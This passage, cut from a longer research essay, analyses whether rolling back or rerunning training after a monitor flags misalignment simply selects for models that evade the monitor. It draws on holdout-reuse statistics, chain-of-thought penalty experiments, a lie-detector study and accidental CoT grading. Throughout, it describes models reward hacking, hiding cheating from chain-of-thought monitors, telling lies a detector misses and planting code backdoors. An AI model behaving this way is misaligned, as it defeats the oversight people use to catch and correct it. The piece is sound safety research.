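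Suppose also that replaying the stage never removes the trait, but has a 1% chance each time of hiding it from the monitor. The loop can then end only when the trait is hidden, after perhaps a hundred replays, and the developer carries on with a misaligned model. A run now produces an aligned model only if it never has either kind of transition, which happens 9.5% of the time. The rest end misaligned, including a few in which the trait arose in the last stage and has not yet had time to show.

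If a replay can also remove the trait, the result depends on how likely removal is compared with concealment. When removal is nine times as likely, nine loops in ten end with the trait removed. Allowing more replays doesn't change that proportion, because it only gives the loop more time to reach either removal or concealment. Going back two stages helps because that checkpoint predates the trait. Even full restarts, which are the worse policy when signs of the trait appear promptly, would produce a sound model more than half the time, compared with less than a tenth for the one-stage rollback.

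In his essay for Anthropic, Bowman plans to rewind as far as necessary, so the distance depends on the diagnosis. In OpenAI's persona experiment, an internal measure detected a problem that the behavioural test missed, which is a reason to rewind too far rather than too little. A developer who relies on a behavioural test and goes back only to the last checkpoint that passed it may restart from a checkpoint that already has the problem. If the flag returns after every rollback to the same checkpoint, that strongly suggests the problem was already there.

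### Letting each verdict guide the next change

In an informed rerun, developers change the training recipe. They usually check whether the change worked by running the same monitor again, and try another change if the model still fails. If they use each result to choose the next change, they are searching for a recipe that passes the monitor. That recipe could produce an aligned model or a misaligned one that the monitor fails to flag, and developers can't tell which from the monitor's results alone.

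Statisticians have studied a closely related problem with validation sets (also called holdout or test sets). The first measurement is fair, but later ones may not be once the analyst has used the result to decide what to try next.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how misleading a reused holdout set can be. The experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and one of two labels chosen at random. Because the labels were random, no predictor could be expected to be right more than 50% of the time on new data. The analyst kept only the attributes that correlated strongly enough with the label, and in the same direction, in both sets. The analyst then took the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set and combined them in a vote to predict the label.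 The resulting predictor scored over 63% on both sets.

The analyst never fitted anything to the holdout set and used it only to veto attributes that failed a check. Each surviving attribute happened to point slightly in the right direction in the holdout set, and 500 of these chance agreements together produced a convincing result. A monitor that vetoes changes to a training procedure has much the same role as the holdout set.

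The more the vetoes reveal, the more damage they can do. After k yes-or-no verdicts there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, and the analyst might respond differently to each. Suppose that for any one history fixed in advance, the holdout set misleads the analyst with probability at most β. Then for an analyst who reacts to the verdicts, the probability is at most 2ᵏ × β. Ten verdicts can raise a risk of one in a million to about one in a thousand. But if at most one of the ten was a failure, there are only eleven possible histories, and the risk is at most eleven in a million.

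Dwork and colleagues built two methods for reusing a holdout set safely. One, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions and stops after a set number of questions or a much smaller set number of failures. The other, Thresholdout, compares a predictor's score on the training set with its score on the holdout set. It returns only the training score unless the two differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, in which case it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a budget. The number of safe questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided few of them uncover overfitting. On the random data, Thresholdout gave the analyst a valid estimate of the predictor's accuracy.

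Applied to rollback, the result suggests that flags make a monitor unreliable much faster than passes do. Developers who seldom see a flag could rely on the same monitor for a long time, but those who see flags repeatedly and adjust the training procedure in response learn a lot about what the monitor will let through.

The comparison is limited because the guarantees apply only to patterns that happen to appear in one set of examples and would vanish in another set from the same source. They don't apply to the systematic blind spots a monitor can have. If nobody writes test prompts about a certain topic, a fresh batch from the same writers won't cover it either, and neither noise nor a budget will help.

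*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* applies this worry to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. It argues that this training probably fixes some problems, but also selects for behaviour in the areas where people systematically overlook problems, which makes the remaining ones harder to see. This does not require a very capable model. Informed reruns can have the same effect, though more slowly.

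### Years of reuse on ImageNet

For about a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures, and used earlier scores to tune later classifiers. If reusing a test set were as harmful in practice as it can be in theory, these benchmarks, among the most popular in machine learning, should have become unreliable long ago.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for the damage by testing old and new classifiers on new test sets. They made these sets by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could, including the instructions for the people labelling the images. Every model did worse on the new sets, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%.

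Later models gained more accuracy on the new pictures than on the old ones. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against overfitting as the cause of the lower scores, because if years of tuning had merely fitted models to the old pictures, the later models should have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were a little harder. When they built another ImageNet test set from the pictures that human labellers had most readily accepted, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test.

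If reuse had hurt every model by roughly the same amount, the comparison would not have shown it. Still, the result counts against the idea that repeated selection on one test must soon make the test worthless. It is the best evidence for the relaxed view of informed reruns.

The explanation affects whether that view carries over. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may in effect have protected the test by responding mainly to clear improvements, which limits what they learn from it. They also suggest that ordinary training may produce too narrow a range of models for anyone to find one that does well on the test by luck. Mania, Miller and colleagues found support for the second idea in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both models were right, or both wrong, about the same picture. This happened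 for 85% of pictures on average, whereas models with the same accuracies and unrelated errors would have matched on 62%. When models are this similar, testing another one adds little to the chance of finding one that does well by luck.

The size of the test matters too. If researchers choose k models without looking at the test's n examples, the measured error rates are off by an amount on the order of √(log k / n). If they choose each model in response to earlier scores, that amount can reach the order of √(k/n) in the worst case. Ignoring constant factors, a thousand models tested on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would give errors of about 1 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Mania and colleagues calculated more exactly that 257,397 typical models, chosen in advance, could be tested on those images with a 95% chance that every measured accuracy is within one point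 of the true value.

Alignment tests are often far smaller than ImageNet's test set. The behavioural test in OpenAI's persona experiment had 44 prompts. If each prompt counts as one test example, the error could be about 23 points for ten models chosen in advance, and nearly 50 for ten chosen in response to earlier scores. These are worst cases of a crude bound, but they show why the history of ImageNet shouldn't reassure anyone about a short list of prompts.

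Similarity between runs also creates a problem that it didn't create on ImageNet. If successive runs come from nearly the same recipe, they probably share their faults, including any that the monitor misses. The developer is then less likely to get one lucky run among many, and more likely to get runs that are all wrong in the same way.

A larger difference is that Recht and colleagues could check the old test against human judgment, since a person can look at a picture and say whether it shows a dog. There is not yet an equally reliable way to tell whether a model that has passed every monitor is aligned. ImageNet therefore shows that a score can remain a useful estimate of the same score on similar examples after years of reuse, but it does not show whether a monitor's verdict would remain a useful estimate of alignment.

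### How many rounds the monitors can stand

In his essay for Anthropic, Bowman says that if a model gets through the Bumpers loop only after many rounds, developers should worry that they have selected one that evades the tests. How soon they should worry depends on the quality and variety of the monitors. He thinks developers with excellent versions of everything on his list could plausibly run the loop thousands of times without meaningfully weakening the tests. The loop could fail after a handful of rounds if they have only two or three monitors and some bad luck. He adds that these numbers also depend on how likely misalignment was to begin with, and that it would be hard to be very confident in the estimate of thousands.

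Suppose that every run is misaligned, that each monitor misses one misaligned run in ten, and that the misses are independent. Six monitors together then miss one run in a million, so a thousand runs would produce 0.001 passes on average. A pass after a thousand rounds would therefore be good evidence that the run wasn't misaligned, unless the developer had started out almost certain that every run would be. With three monitors, a thousand misaligned runs would produce one pass on average, and with two they would produce ten, so a pass would be very weak evidence.

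The lower figure applies only if the monitors are weaker. If two monitors make unrelated errors and each misses one misaligned run in ten, the chance that at least one of five misaligned runs passes both is about 5%. If each misses three in ten, the chance rises to 38%. So Bowman's warning about a handful of rounds is fair for mediocre monitors, but rather pessimistic for good ones whose errors are unrelated.

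His figure of thousands depends much more on that independence. If one misaligned run in a hundred has a fault that none of the six monitors can detect, about ten in a thousand misaligned runs will pass, almost regardless of how good the monitors are otherwise. Six methods that rely on the same list of worrying behaviours could easily share a gap of that size.

The arithmetic also ignores learning by assuming the same chance of a miss in every round, whereas Bowman recommends changing the procedure each time. Suppose that every change makes a misaligned run just 1% more likely, in relative terms, to escape all six monitors. This makes no practical difference after five rounds, but after a thousand the chance of escape has grown about 21,000-fold, from one in a million to about one in fifty, and the thousand rounds would have produced about two misaligned passes. A developer would find it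 very hard to measure such a small change per round, and the chance of escape could instead fall if the changes address causes. Bowman wants developers to treat the cause and not merely mask the first symptoms, but after many rounds it becomes uncertain whether they have done so.

*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also stresses the quality of detectors. It suggests that researchers could study how to prevent misalignment by iterating against their detectors, or even training against them, and that this would be more useful the more robust the detectors were. This approach fits research, where a model that fools the detector is an informative failure, better than it fits choosing a model for release.

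The ImageNet result makes fast drift seem less likely than theory alone would suggest. This lends some support to Bowman's optimism about excellent monitors, but not enough to extend it to thousands of rounds. A programme that needed thousands of rounds would also have produced thousands of flags. By the reasoning about recipes of unknown quality, those flags would give its developers good reason to doubt their whole approach long before the loop converged. Bowman says that the more rounds developers need, the more they should want new tests to introduce late in the process.

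### Whether a model can become undetectable without first being caught

In the ten-stage example, a sound run had a 1% chance per stage of going wrong unseen. People disagree about whether the real chance is above zero, and the comparison between the two policies depends on it. If it is 5% per stage and the chance of a visible transition stays at 20%, the one-stage rollback ends in unseen misalignment 48% of the time, and full restarts do so 77% of the time. If it is zero and signs of misalignment appear promptly, both policies always end with a sound model.

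A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor* suspects that the chance of a model becoming a strong schemer without first being a weak one is close to zero. The commenter argues that if Agent-2, a fictional AI system in the AI 2027 forecast, doesn't start as a schemer, it would have to become a weak schemer before a strong one. The monitor can catch a weak schemer, but training against the monitor would turn it into a strong one. The commenter would rather try many training environments and discard any that produces a weak schemer, along with the schemer itself.

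If this is right, rollback is close to an ideal policy, and the main danger is failing to go back far enough. If the monitor flagged the problem late, the checkpoint would already contain the weak schemer, and repeated retraining from that checkpoint could turn it into a strong one.

Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, gives reasons for the opposite view in *Deep Deceptiveness*. In his story, an AI system designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory. Long instructions cause delays because human operators read them before the work starts. The developers have trained the system not to think about getting round the operators, so its reasoning stalls whenever it heads that way. Another process, which unblocks stalled reasoning, translates the problem into an abstract graph like those it uses for strategy games and network routing. The system searches the graph and finds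 a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen much smaller requests first. The plan avoids the operators' scrutiny, but it doesn't trigger the detectors for deceptive thoughts because they have never had to work on graphs.

The commenter's argument relies on change being gradual. Soares accepts that training moves the weights in small steps but denies that every property of interest must therefore change in small steps. The system can learn to translate and solve problems over a long series of honest tasks. The skill is already mature when the system first applies it to its operators, so its first deception is competent.

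Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect real systems to reason in such a human way. Mark Xu, of the alignment research group ARC, asked him why a system blocked from one line of thought would resort to something as elaborate as a graph search when there should be far more mundane workarounds. Soares granted that this needed more explanation. A monitor has a better chance of catching mundane evasion, so if that usually comes first, the detectable stage the commenter described would still occur.

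His developers also train against deception, unlike developers who only roll back. Under rollback alone, a model would have no trained aversion to deception to work around, but selection would still occur. If one run produces the plan in plain words and another produces it through the graph, developers discard the first and keep the second.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a model develops a motive to deceive before it develops the skill. If it acquires the motive while it is still clumsy, it will probably go through a stage in which frequent inspection can catch it. It may never go through such a stage if it becomes skilled first and only later encounters a situation where deception would benefit it. Hubinger described the same possibility when he warned that a monitor that works early in training can fail later. If so, the commenter could be right about weak models and Soares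 about strong ones, and the chance of an unseen transition would rise during training.

Bowman's essay for Anthropic offers some evidence for the commenter's view. He writes that by April 2025 researchers had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. This is weak evidence, because although such a case could have come to light by causing trouble after release, misalignment that evades every test may also go unrecognised in use. Bowman thinks that once models are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, it becomes more plausible that they will find ways past the monitors that no human tester would have thought of, and convergence of the loop would then be weaker evidence of alignment.

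Internal monitors might find a stage that behavioural tests miss, as progress measures did in small networks that learned modular arithmetic. But in Soares's story, the model first develops a general ability to restate problems, and a monitor that flagged this ability would flag every capable model.

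## Experiments that trained models against a monitor

*AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 27, he wrote that anyone who optimises against a detector of unaligned thoughts is partly optimising for aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned ones that are harder to detect. He concluded: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

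The claim describes two effects of training pressure but does not quantify either. If nearly all the pressure went into making the thoughts aligned, developers could train against their monitors and worry little about the other effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, assumes that it won't. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes his rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the tools that reveal how the model produced it, because developers rely on those tools to learn that something is wrong. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher quoted in the same post, sees no fundamental reason for such a rule. He argues that all training pushes on some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that which proxies can withstand the pressure is an empirical question.

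### Penalising the chain of thought

Much of this debate goes back to an experiment that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, for instance by getting the unit tests (short programs that check whether code works) to pass without writing the code the task asked for. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking. A monitor read the model's chain of thought for signs that it planned to cheat, and the training procedure penalised the model when the monitor found any.

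The model kept cheating, but its chain of thought no longer made the cheating obvious. Baker and colleagues could tell because they had another way to identify cheating solutions. Cundy and Gleave (2025) point out in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that Baker and colleagues used this ground truth only for evaluation. A developer without it would see the flag disappear and not know why, which is the problem Hubinger describes.

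MacDermott's example similarly assumes that a penalty turns visible misalignment into invisible misalignment. But Josh Levy argues, in a comment that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises, that Baker and colleagues had made that outcome unusually easy to reach. The monitor that set the penalty could read the model's reasoning but not its tool calls or code edits. Baker and colleagues chose this to study pressure on the chain of thought by itself, and acknowledged that showing the monitor everything would be more natural. Levy argues that the choice made obfuscation the easiest option, since the model could go on acting exactly as before and change only what it wrote beforehand. If the monitor had also seen the actions, hiding the cheating in both the reasoning and the actions might have been harder than solving the task.

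Levy is right that the result doesn't show what a penalty does in general. It is less clear that a better-informed monitor would have been enough. In *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, Anthropic researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put backdoors (deliberate hidden weaknesses) into code without a monitor noticing. One monitor read only the finished code. Another read the code and the reasoning together, which is roughly what Levy asks for. The model learned to use its reasoning to get past either monitor alone. When researchers trained it against both at once, it could not use its reasoning to plant more backdoors without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning. (These details come from *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, whose author had an AI model fill them in, so they call for a little caution.)

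A full view therefore did not protect a single monitor, but adding another monitor with a narrower view helped. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Levy, because Anthropic's model was rewarded for planting backdoors and had no honest alternative. His argument requires a task that the model can also solve properly with little more effort than cheating.

### When two parts of the reward conflict

In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict: When can we safely optimize Chain-of-Thought?*, Kaufmann and colleagues try to predict which kinds of pressure on the chain of thought do damage. They treat the reward in reinforcement learning as the sum of two terms, one that depends on the final output and one that depends on the chain of thought. Roughly, the terms conflict if high-scoring reasoning makes a high-scoring output less likely, are aligned if each helps the other, and are orthogonal if they have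 little effect on each other.

The prediction is that conflicting terms reduce monitorability (the extent to which a model's chain of thought helps people oversee it), orthogonal terms leave it unchanged, and aligned terms improve it. Kaufmann and colleagues classified a set of training environments in this way and trained language models in them. Training with conflicting terms reduced monitorability, as predicted. Conflicting terms were also difficult to optimise, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that training does not easily produce obfuscation.

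In the OpenAI experiment, the two reward terms conflicted. The output term rewarded passing the tests by any means, while the chain-of-thought term penalised plans to cheat. A model that planned its cheating openly was penalised, and a model that gave up cheating lost the output reward whenever it could not solve the task honestly. Levy's proposal would have changed the output term, because a monitor that saw the actions could have removed the advantage of visible cheating. The conflict would then have been limited to cheating that the monitor could not recognise even when it saw the actions.

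This makes some pressure on the chain of thought look much less dangerous than the OpenAI result alone suggests. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively proposes that rewarding legible reasoning is nearly orthogonal to most output rewards, while penalising talk of reward hacking conflicts with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the OpenAI experiment, had reached a similar view for different reasons. He thinks feedback on reasoning and feedback on results are each fairly safe alone but should not be mixed. Feedback on reasoning alone trains the model to imitate a teacher, which he expects to be safe but uncompetitive. Feedback on results alone produces plenty of reward hacking, but developers can see it in the chain of thought.

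OpenAI proposed avoiding this conflict by leaving the chain of thought out of the reward and using monitors that see only the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, shows that obfuscation can still occur, through two mechanisms. A model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe as well. Because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe output more likely, so that training reinforces both. The paper offers a mitigation for each mechanism. Developers therefore cannot rule out pressure on the chain of thought by classifying the reward terms, because the pressure can arise even when no term scores the chain of thought.

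### A lie detector in the training pipeline

Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, studied when training with a monitor makes a model honest and when it makes the model evasive. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example contains background information for an AI assistant, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. In one, a company's finance chief asks an entertainment app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened with the app's recommendations. According to the background, the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer is that nothing happened. Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the earlier context, which leaves little room for argument about what a lie is.

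Cundy and Gleave simulated two kinds of labeller. The cheap ones can't recognise a lie and prefer deceptive answers because they sound better, while the expensive ones can recognise a lie and prefer the truth. A lie detector sends the answers it flags to the expensive labellers and the rest to the cheap ones. The detector is a simple statistical classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples, which they kept out of the later training.

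The resulting scores are 2 for a lie the detector misses, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it catches. The labellers turn these scores into choices with some randomness, preferring an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. They rarely prefer a detected lie to the truth (5% of the time according to the paper, although its own formula gives 12%). The incentive to lie therefore remains, and a model that could always fool the detector would do best by lying every time.

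In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about the study, Cundy stresses that the detector is not part of the reward function and affects the model only through the preference labels. Developers could therefore train against their monitor without realizing it. Cundy and Gleave observe that giving human labellers a "deception alarm" amounts to the same procedure, though it may sound harmless.

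The experiments used two algorithms to train models on the labels. GRPO is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it generates itself. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model trained on the labels scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. DPO is off-policy in this set-up. It trains the model directly on the dataset's fixed pairs of answers, without generating or scoring new ones.

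The results depended heavily on the detector's true-positive rate, the share of lies it catches. With GRPO, models trained with a detector that caught more than about 80% of lies mostly told the truth, but the deception rate jumped to over 85% when the detector caught less than about 75%. With DPO, the deception rate rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed under 25% at realistic true-positive rates.

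The reward scheme shows how much the GRPO models must have adapted to the detector. Suppose a model tells lies like those in the dataset and the detector catches a share t of them. The average reward for a lie is then 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t. The reward for the truth is 1, so lying is the worse choice once the detector catches more than a third of the lies. The GRPO models kept lying even when the detector could catch around two thirds of ordinary lies, because they had moved to lies that it caught much less often. The detector scores support this. In one model that lied 93% of the time, almost every answer scored below the detector's threshold.

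Half the answers in DolusChat are lies. If someone used the same detector only to delete the answers it flagged, and it never flagged a truthful answer, lies would make up (1 − t)/(2 − t) of the remaining answers, where t is the fraction of lies it flags. The table compares this share with the results for three trained models that Cundy and Gleave examined on 100 prompts.

| Algorithm | Lies the detector catches | Lies told by the trained model | Lies left after filtering the dataset |
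|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | 5% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% | 30% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% | 15% |

The exact match for DPO is a coincidence, because DPO's labels also reward undetected lies, whereas a filter rewards nothing. The middle row is more informative. A mediocre detector still helps as a filter, reducing the share of lies from 50% to 30%, but using it to train a model that can explore produced a model that lied almost all the time.

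The other important setting was the strength of KL regularisation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the answers the model is likely to give with those a reference model would give, and GRPO maximises

reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model).

A larger β penalizes the model more for drifting from the reference, which was fairly honest in this study. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the rate of lying fell towards zero as β rose. With a detector that caught about 90%, β made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave think the model stayed honest in that case because the reward model had too few successful lies to learn from. GRPO with a stronger reward model generally produced more deception at the same true-positive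 rate.

This suggests that the 80% mark depends on Cundy and Gleave's reward model and dataset as much as on the detector. Larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern, so they might learn from the few lies that a very good detector misses, but detectors that read activations also get more accurate as models grow. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with size across models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They also doubt that developers of the largest models can rely on strong KL regularisation, because training for reasoning models uses ever smaller values of β.

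The detector caught about 68% of lies when its threshold wrongly flagged one truthful answer in a thousand, and about 91% when it wrongly flagged one in a hundred. False alarms cost money, so developers have a financial reason to choose the threshold with fewer of them. Under GRPO, that choice could produce a mostly deceptive model instead of a mostly honest one.

FAR.AI's later work, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, uses a setting closer to that of Baker and colleagues. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the researchers used coding tasks on which models naturally learn to cheat by writing the expected test answers into the program. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect deception on unrelated material, and then used the probes to penalise the models. Some models learned to evade the probes, changing both their activations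 and what they wrote. With a large enough penalty and strong enough KL regularisation, models became honest instead.

A larger penalty can help even if pressure on a monitor causes obfuscation, because cheating carries some risk of detection and a larger penalty lowers its expected reward. KL regularisation also penalises the model for changing enough to evade the monitor. If both penalties are high, solving the task becomes the better option. It is hard for developers to know whether their own penalties are high enough. In the FAR.AI and OpenAI experiments, the researchers could tell an honest model from an evasive one after training because they knew which answers were lies and which programs were cheats, but a developer who could do that reliably would have much less need of the monitor.

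### Chains of thought graded by accident

Some developers have accidentally done something similar to what these researchers did on purpose. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during reinforcement learning for some of its recent models, it had mistakenly given graders the chains of thought of the models they were grading. A grader is a language model that reads a transcript and gives it a score, which feeds into the reward. OpenAI found the error after building a system to detect such exposure automatically and running it on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader was used in 1.5% of training episodes (attempts at a task).

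Redwood Research saw a draft and published an independent assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitorability, mainly because seeing the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' scores on a monitorability test stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that its monitorability score was unaffected, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

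Redwood Research mostly agrees. Its reviewer says the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small for these measurements to detect. About 1.5% of episodes were affected. If a model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of those, and the grader penalized it only then, the penalty would apply in about 15 episodes per million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). Over enough training, the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals without otherwise changing its chain of thought, and the monitorability score would stay the same. The reviewer considers it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the exposure caused the models to suppress something of this kind.

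Fifteen in a million could still be a large amount of training, because the total may be enormous. OpenAI treats the total as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research thinks that even a tiny fraction of it could exceed the amount of reinforcement learning in almost any published study of how quickly monitorability degrades. OpenAI also ran its own experiments, and all but one put more samples under this kind of pressure than any of the affected models had received. The properties it examined did not change, but others, possibly including rare remarks about a misaligned goal, may change faster.

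The reviewer adds that a model that had learned to stay silent in this particular way would probably still reveal a harmful action in its reasoning when it took one. The silence would instead damage the evidence that developers use to decide whether a model is misaligned. This is fairly reassuring for ordinary monitoring after release, but much less so for rollback, which relies on finding signs of bad goals before the model acts on them.

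Anthropic had reported similar mistakes. Its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, reported that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of the model's training episodes. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses this incident and others. A separate error exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. An earlier model, Opus 4, also had its chain of thought exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this.

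Redwood Research thinks that someone who read 100 random inputs to the reward function, and knew what to look for, would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. For an error that affects 0.01% of inputs, the same audit would find an example less than 1% of the time. Outsiders praised OpenAI for seemingly having kept its own chains of thought free of such training pressure, shortly before OpenAI discovered that it hadn't. Developers and well-informed outsiders can therefore both be wrong about whether a monitor is held out, meaning that its verdicts have played no part in training.

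Accidents may not be the largest source of pressure either. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, largely because of training, but not mainly because of these errors. He suggests that pressure on the answers spreads to the thinking because the models don't distinguish sharply between the two. Output-only monitors can cause similar generalisation. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, which could pass on habits from the older models' chains of thought.

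Outsiders can now check some of this. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability suite and the code for its metric (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). The release helps with effects large enough for the metric to detect, but not with the rare omissions that worry Redwood Research.

### From a penalty to a rollback

A penalty and a rollback both reward the absence of a flag, and neither punishes misalignment that the monitor misses. But a penalty can train the model on far more information from the monitor. In the lie-detector study, the detector helped to label tens of thousands of pairs of answers, and GRPO could then test variations on each answer against a reward model trained on those labels. A developer who discards twenty runs has only twenty flags, one per run, and after a blind restart none of them is used to train the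 new weights. MacDermott similarly distinguishes moving weights towards nearby behaviour that escapes the flag from choosing among runs that arise anyway.

The gap between GRPO and DPO fits this explanation. Both algorithms used the same prompts, answers and labels, but DPO gave the model no chance to try something and learn that it passed, and its models lied much less when the detector was weak. A blind restart gives the next model no information about the monitor, whereas DPO still changes the weights in response to the detector's outputs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

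If the developers in the lie-detector study used rollback, they would train a model with only the cheap labellers, who prefer lies, and then test it with the detector, which catches only 57% of lies. The model would presumably lie most of the time, but training would not have adapted its lies to the detector. If the detector's misses were independent, it would miss ten lies in a row about once in 4,600 tries, so even a detector far too weak to use in training would catch this run almost every time. It would catch the next run too, since the same labellers would reward the same lies, and the developers would keep discarding models until they changed the labelling or ran out of money. A model that passed would most likely be one whose lies were all of a kind the detector misses.

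So the most alarming result, near-total evasion of a monitor that looked adequate, does not carry over to blind reruns, and neither does the abrupt change at a true-positive rate of about 75%. A filter gets worse gradually as its monitor gets worse, in line with the odds formula. KL regularisation has no direct counterpart, because it limits how far training pulls a model from the reference model, and a blind restart exerts no such pull.

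Levy's objection applies almost unchanged to rollback and retraining. A monitor that reads only the reasoning will pass a run that cheats without stating a plan there, whether or not anything trained the model to leave the plan out. The conflict that Kaufmann and colleagues describe also has an equivalent. A task that rewards cheating does so in every rerun, and a filter that removes only visible cheating keeps the runs with hidden cheating along with the honest ones. In an informed rerun, developers can remove the source of the problem by repairing the task, provided they don't just adjust the instructions until the model stops mentioning its plans.

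One mechanism behind obfuscation from output-only monitors may also apply, more weakly, to selecting among runs. If safe-looking reasoning tends to accompany safe-looking outputs, choosing runs by their outputs will also favour runs with safe-looking reasoning. Training can strengthen that association at every step, whereas selection can only use whatever association already exists among the runs.

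Redwood Research warns that selecting against the reward hacking developers observe might only obscure a model's tendency to hack, by pushing it toward misbehavior that is more likely to go undetected. The experiments support this warning for penalties under some conditions. Blind restarts avoid that pressure, but only if the monitor's verdicts have stayed out of training. If the reward function had access to the chain of thought in 8% of episodes, a developer who discards runs based on a chain-of-thought monitor may be choosing among models that have already learned what to leave out of their chain of thought. In that case, the warnings about penalties also apply to the filter.

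## Evidence on selection without a training penalty

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of blind reruns. In such a test, researchers would take a training recipe that sometimes produces misaligned models, run it many times, discard the runs that a monitor flags, and examine the survivors with a held-out monitor. They would also need to know which survivors were really misaligned, perhaps by planting a fault that they could later trigger at will. The lack of a published test is a little surprising, since a small version looks affordable and alignment researchers already fine-tune models by the hundred. Published work bears on parts of the question, such as how much runs differ by chance and how a model changes when it learns from filtered answers.

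### What a new seed changes

A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. A blind rerun changes only the seed, so it can help or harm only to the extent that the seed affects the outcome of training.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five copies of a model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings except the seed, by scoring how harmful their answers were. It repeated this for several models and datasets. Fine-tuning always made the models substantially more harmful than the original. The widest gap between seeds was in a small Llama model, whose harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Some of that gap came from randomness in how the models generated their answers, not from training.

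Plant and animal breeders use a formula that shows how little selection could do with such a gap. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average of a trait among the selected differs from the average of the whole group by

i × r × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the trait, r is its correlation with whatever the breeder selects on, and i depends only on the share kept. Keeping the best fifth gives an i of 1.4, and keeping the best hundredth gives 2.7. A gap of 0.09 across five runs suggests that σ is about 0.04. Even a perfect monitor (r = 1) that kept only the safest fifth of the runs would therefore lower average harmfulness by about 0.05, for five times the training cost. The formula limits the damage as well, because selection can't do much to a hidden trait that hardly varies between seeds.

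However, a bell curve is a poor model of a rare, all-or-nothing change. If one run in fifty ended in deceptive alignment, a set of five seeds would include no such run about nine times in ten.

Seeds may matter more in reinforcement learning, where chance also affects which answers the model tries. *Why2Speak* (2026), a paper on whether models' reasoning is faithful, compares two reward objectives with three seeds each. On its measure of "behavioral dependence", one objective gave results from −0.07 to +0.11 depending on the seed, and results varied more between seeds than between objectives. Three seeds are very few, and the measure isn't one of misalignment. Still, if developers doing an informed rerun change the reward and the next run looks better, the improvement may be due only to the different seed.

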